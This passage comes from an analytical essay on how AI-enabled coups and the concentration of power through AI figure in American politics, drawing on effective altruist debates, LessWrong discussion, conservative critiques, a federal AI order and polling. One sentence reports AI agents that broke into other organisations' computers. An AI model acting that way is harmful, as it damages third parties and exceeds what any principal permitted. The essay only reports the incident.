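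80,000 Hours lists the danger of publicity among the main arguments against working on the problem. Publicising how a small group could gain power might give ambitious people ideas, and if everybody thinks that everybody else is consolidating power, the warning could "trigger a scramble for power". 80,000 Hours therefore favours work that a power-seeker would find hard to exploit, such as audits and transparency, over detailed descriptions of how to stage a coup. For now it advises most people to keep the problem in mind and leave direct work to those with good judgement and colleagues who will correct them.

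This is sensible advice, though Forethought's own report mostly describes in detail how a coup might work. Forethought would probably answer that nobody can design safeguards against a plan they haven't thought through. The risk of a scramble for power is a stronger objection to vague alarm than to specific rules. A speech about the other side's plans gives listeners a reason to seize power first, whereas a law requiring military AI to come from several suppliers constrains everyone, including the people who proposed it.

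### Whether to oppose Trump openly

Effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, have funded a good deal of AI safety research. After Trump returned to office, some of them began to ask whether protecting American democracy should be one of their priorities. Their arguments were far more about Trump than about AI-enabled coups, but they influenced how people in AI safety talked about politics.

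Ozy Brennan's *American effective altruists should probably donate to political candidates* (2025) argues for open opposition to Trump. Brennan calls Trump's attempt to overturn the 2020 election a coup and says its incompetence does not excuse it. The piece argues that Trump's first term still resembled an ordinary Republican presidency because aides and officials worked round him, but that in his second he has gone after the civil service, prosecutors, the courts, the states, universities and the press all at once. Brennan concedes that America has not gone as far as some other countries where democracy has eroded, since Trump has not carried out mass arrests of opponents or passed laws to bring the courts under his control.

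Brennan's argument about AI is separate and rests on timing. An article persuaded Brennan that AGI was about as likely to arrive by around 2030 as to arrive only decades later. Even a 5 per cent chance of the earlier date would frighten Brennan, because the Trump administration would then write the rules. It has replaced experts with loyalists, and it takes advice from Marc Andreessen, a technology investor who dismisses worries about AI risk and profits from the industry. Brennan fears careless regulation and human extinction, but does not argue that Trump would use AI to stay in power.

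Brennan argued that ordinary donors could matter because federal law limits each donor to $7,000 per candidate, half for the primary and half for the general election. Giving the maximum to every candidate on Brennan's main list would cost $64,000, and even a billionaire could give those candidates no more. Direct donations also go further than spending by outside groups, because candidates get cheaper advertising and can follow a single plan. For donors who cared about AI, Brennan recommended two Democratic state legislators running for Congress, Alex Bores in New York and Scott Wiener in California, who had both worked on AI regulation. Brennan advised other donors to support moderates who could win Republican seats, even if the donors disliked the candidates' views.

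Brennan's essay shows that elections matter and that money can help, but a reader who liked it noticed that it does not compare a dollar given to a candidate with a dollar given to malaria nets or an AI safety group. That is a serious omission for a movement built on such comparisons.

Opponents also worried that if AGI might arrive under Trump, safety researchers would need his officials to listen to them, which would be harder to achieve for a movement known for funding his opponents. One effective altruist argued online that taking sides in 2024 would have made the movement's organisations less useful once Trump had won. The same person doubted that the movement could have changed the result, since it had failed at the apparently easier job of getting California to adopt an AI safety bill, SB 1047. Some members had also preferred Trump to Kamala Harris, so members' efforts would partly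 have cancelled out. Another effective altruist questioned whether the movement had any talent for politics and cited the failed removal of Sam Altman.

A few participants rejected the premise. One argued that a president's power to fire executive branch employees is a form of accountability to the voters, whether or not one likes the particular dismissals. The same participant thought it very unlikely that Trump would seriously harass former officials, interfere with elections or openly defy a court, and hoped he would reduce the risk of nuclear war. The person who had started the discussion replied that Trump might not need to carry out his threats, because officials who feared retaliation might stop acting as a check on him.

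Only one of these exchanges came close to the subject of AI-enabled coups. A participant wanted effective altruists to press Dario Amodei of Anthropic to stop presenting AI as a contest between democracies and China, and to cut ties with Palantir. The participant argued that if AGI arrived under this administration, a great deal would depend on how closely the AI companies had tied themselves to the security services. The reply was that Anthropic was unlikely to act against its own interests to please a movement to which Amodei did not feel accountable, and that China winning the race might be worse. Anthropic broke with the Pentagon in 2026 over surveillance and autonomous weapons, and lost federal contracts as a result.

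Brennan found the argument about access strong enough to justify an exception. Brennan argued that anyone able and willing to work in the Trump administration should not donate, because donations are public, and should probably take the job. Such people could make AI policy somewhat saner, and could refuse if asked to help undermine democracy. Officials who can refuse are therefore central to both Brennan's politics and Forethought's theory.

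The exception solves the problem for individuals better than for the movement. An official with a clean donation record may still suffer if his superiors think that everyone who worries about AI safety is a Democrat. But a movement that stays silent to keep its access may give up its independence for meetings that change nothing. The argument mostly depends on what access had achieved under Trump, and neither side had much evidence about that.

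Style also affected how readers received these warnings. One effective altruist, whose post had received minus 29 votes, asked a month later whether readers still felt the same. The author now warned that Trump was trying to turn the United States into his own version of Russia. A sympathetic reader blamed the original post's reception mostly on the way it was written, and supplied an AI-written version in the movement's usual terms. It described a raised probability of "stable totalitarianism", then covered the size of the problem, how much others were spending on it and what might help. The author was grateful. The exchange is weak evidence, but it suggests that these readers objected at least partly because the original post raised alarm without arguing for it.

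### Looking for a fair test

*What's a good methodology for "is Trump unusual about executive overreach / institution erosion / corruption?"*, a LessWrong post by Raemon and Elizabeth, asked readers to agree on a method for testing whether the alarm was justified before anyone collected the data. Raemon wrote that he and most of his colleagues had been fairly apolitical for 15 years, and that recent events seemed to him unusually bad. But he also knew that he lived in a bubble that showed him bad news about Trump all day, and that a steady supply of such stories can make anything look abnormal, even if they are true.

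He planned to have about 250 AI agents search the web for each year of American history, combining the president's name with phrases such as "executive overreach" or "disobeying court order". They would record each incident and its source in a spreadsheet. Other agents would remove duplicates, judge whether the sources looked genuine, and copy out the key sentence word for word. He also planned to collect simpler measures, such as the number of executive orders, pardons, and troops deployed without Congress's approval, and the change in each president's wealth while in office.

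Readers raised several good objections:

- The questions came from accusations against Trump, so they would miss other kinds of wrongdoing. By counting presidents who lied under oath, a researcher could conclude that Bill Clinton was the most corrupt in history, and overlook the Teapot Dome scandal of the 1920s, in which a cabinet member leased the government's oil for bribes.
- Many of the measures count conflict between a president and the rest of the government. They can't show who was in the right.
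- Language models may lean left. One reader suggested testing this by swapping Biden's name for Trump's in recent news stories and seeing whether the model's judgement changed, though the swap would make nonsense of some stories.
- Searches find what journalists chose to cover, and they covered some presidents and periods far more thoroughly than others.

The number of court orders a president has defied depends on how defiance is defined. Brennan writes that Trump has openly defied as many as a third of the orders against him. One of Raemon's readers doubted that any president had truly ignored a court. Presidents usually lose on one legal ground, try the same policy on another, and drag out the appeals. Biden did something like this after the Supreme Court rejected his plan to forgive student debt. A researcher who counts only open refusal will find little defiance, but including these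 manoeuvres would add many cases under several presidents. Another commenter suggested counting judges' formal findings that officials had violated an order. That seems the best measure suggested, since judges have to give reasons and appeals courts can check them.

It is also hard to tell whether a president is continuing a trend or doing something new. One reader noted that the Obama administration had claimed the power to kill an American citizen far from any battlefield without justifying it in court. If each administration takes over the powers its predecessor won and reaches for more, a president could simply be continuing the trend and still be dangerous, because the trend itself is dangerous.

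Some of Trump's supporters thought the institutions he was attacking were corrupt and deserved it, so proof that his conduct was unprecedented would only please them. Raemon said he had some sympathy with the idea of tearing down a bad government to build a better one, but saw no sign that anything good would follow. He eventually conceded that his framing did not work for engaging Trump's active supporters. One commenter suggested that he ask them what he was missing.

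One reader replied with a list of things that would make many supporters think Trump much worse than average, such as openly defying the Supreme Court without any plausible legal argument, knowingly deporting a citizen, or cutting off a state's funds purely for political reasons. The reader complained that most of Trump's critics had no similar list of things that would improve their view of him. Elizabeth answered that she had looked at one proposed measure, foreign investment, found it more favourable to Trump than she expected, and become slightly less worried about the economy. She had not voted in the last presidential election and had mostly voted Republican in California. She is only one example, but she does not seem like a partisan who has made up her mind.

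Readers also disagreed about whether LessWrong should host the discussion at all. The site had long discouraged talk of American politics, partly because of a well-known essay, *Politics is the Mind-Killer*, which advised writers to avoid unnecessary political examples. One reader protested that the site should stay free of politics, but later called the protest an over-reaction. In another discussion on the site, a reader described how political talk could drive people away. If a few supporters of one party left, those who remained would feel freer to criticise that party, more of its supporters would leave, and careful writers would give up. Raemon replied to such worries that people were having these conversations anyway, in private groups that were worse bubbles than LessWrong.

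A fair test would show how unusual Trump is, but Forethought's argument about AI-enabled coups would hold even if he were average. The old advice about political examples applies here. A writer can explain singular loyalty using Hungary or an invented president, but needs Trump to explain how fast American checks on power work, because the cases involve him.

### The concern on the right

Conservatives had their own version of the fear, in which Democrats, regulators and the safety movement were gathering control over AI. In interviews after the 2024 election, Andreessen said that Biden officials had told him and his business partner that the government would allow only a few large AI companies, which it would control, and that funding start-ups was pointless. Forethought would call this exclusive access and would object to it whoever was president. The account rests on the two investors'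 memory of private meetings. It is also in some tension with Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which told agencies to promote competition. But anyone who believed Andreessen had a coherent reason to see Biden as the greater danger.

On 23 July 2025 Trump signed the order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires agencies to buy only language models that are ideologically neutral and truthful when people ask for facts. Neutrality means developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into the answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order singles out ideas about diversity, equity and inclusion for criticism, along with a model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings in pictures. Suppliers can partly meet the neutrality requirement by disclosing a model's system prompt, specifications or test results.

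Much of this resembles Forethought's rule that government AI should not serve partisan interests. Disclosing system prompts would also help expose an instruction like the one that made Grok ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump. But the order names one side's ideas as the leading example of bias and leaves enforcement to agencies the president controls. An administration could use it to penalize a model for answers its officials disliked and call the result neutral. A Democratic president could do the same with a different list of ideas. An independent body might apply the principle more evenly, though few such bodies are now outside the president's control.

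In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning that it was spreading fear to get rules that would hurt its smaller competitors. He has also said that he worries less about killer machines than about governments using AI to watch people and control what they read. Together, these statements suggest he thinks safety rules could help create the concentration of power that safety researchers say they fear.

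Sacks's charge is partly right. Expensive licensing favours companies that can afford lawyers, and Forethought opposes centralising AI development for related reasons. But many of Forethought's proposals, such as audits for secret loyalties and sharing capabilities with Congress, would constrain the biggest companies most. The charge also treats people with quite different aims as one group. "AI safety" includes researchers who want a single government project and researchers who want several competing companies, and they disagree about the question Sacks cares about.

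Some on the right criticised Trump's own side. In early 2025, The New American described DOGE's chatbots and layoffs as a "private takeover of government". The magazine's writer thought as much as 80 per cent of the federal government unconstitutional, but pointed out that Congress was not cutting spending, that Musk's companies were still large contractors, and that the Food and Drug Administration had dismissed staff who reviewed the products of Neuralink, Musk's brain-implant company. The Army had also introduced a tool called CamoGPT to remove references to diversity from training materials, which the article called the first use of AI to reshape ideological instruction in the American military. The article concluded that DOGE was building the next version of the "Deep State" rather than defeating it.

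The New American article makes nearly the same argument as Salvaggio's essay on the AI coup, which came from the opposite political direction. The two would disagree about whether to save the old bureaucracy, but both believed that talk of efficiency was hiding a transfer of power to technology companies. The New American is well outside the Republican mainstream, so its article does not show that many conservatives agreed, but it does show that the argument makes sense to someone who dislikes big government.

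By autumn 2026 a larger conservative outlet, the Epoch Times, had published a similar warning. Burg and Jekielek reported an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project. He said that "whoever controls this army of superintelligences would be able to control the country". Even if a company kept its systems under control, he added, power would be more concentrated than ever before. He said nationalising the industry would only move that power to the presidency, "and then you have to worry about that too".

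Kokotajlo wanted the government to make the five leading companies slow down and put more of their effort into serving customers and medical research. Smaller companies would be exempt, which partly answers Sacks's complaint. The article is mostly about AI agents that broke into other organisations' computers, and it reports Trump's preference for self-regulation without attacking him for it. Kokotajlo's worry about the presidency takes up one sentence, which names nobody. That may be why the newspaper printed it, or the editors may have found him interesting. Readers of a conservative newspaper therefore read that no president should control superintelligent AI while a president many of them supported was in office.

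### What the polls cover

No public survey appears to have asked Americans about AI-enabled coups, or about one person using AI to seize power. Polls on related subjects give some idea of how the answers might divide.

Concern about AI in general is not partisan. In June 2025 the non-partisan Pew Research Center asked about 5,000 American adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. About half of Republicans and half of Democrats said they were more concerned. The question did not mention power or politics, so respondents may have been thinking of other things, such as jobs or education. However, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to trust the United States to regulate AI effectively, as one might expect with a Republican president.

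Views of presidential power depend even more on who is president. For years Pew has asked people to choose between the statement that many of the country's problems could be dealt with more effectively if presidents didn't have to worry so much about Congress or the courts, and the statement that it would be too risky to give presidents more power. During Trump's first term, Republicans became noticeably more willing to choose the first, while Democrats overwhelmingly chose the second. Under Obama, Republicans had been more worried than Democrats about giving presidents more power.

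These results suggest that people might agree about a chief executive who used AI to seize power but divide if a president did it. That is only a guess, because answers to two separate questions don't show how people would answer a combined one. Hearing about a robot army might make a president's supporters more cautious, or it might make them trust him with it more than they would trust anyone else.

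A pollster could test fairly cheaply whether people see talk of AI-enabled coups as partisan. The pollster would randomly divide one large sample into four groups and ask each whether the law should stop one person from controlling most of the army's AI systems. The question would describe that person as "a president" for the first group, "President Trump" for the second, "a Democratic president" for the third and "the head of an AI company" for the fourth. If Republicans' support fell when the question named Trump and Democrats' support fell when it specified a president of their own party, the survey would have measured partisanship on both sides. Comparing the answers about "a president" with those about "the head of an AI company" would show which threat each party takes more seriously, and so which safeguards it might vote for.
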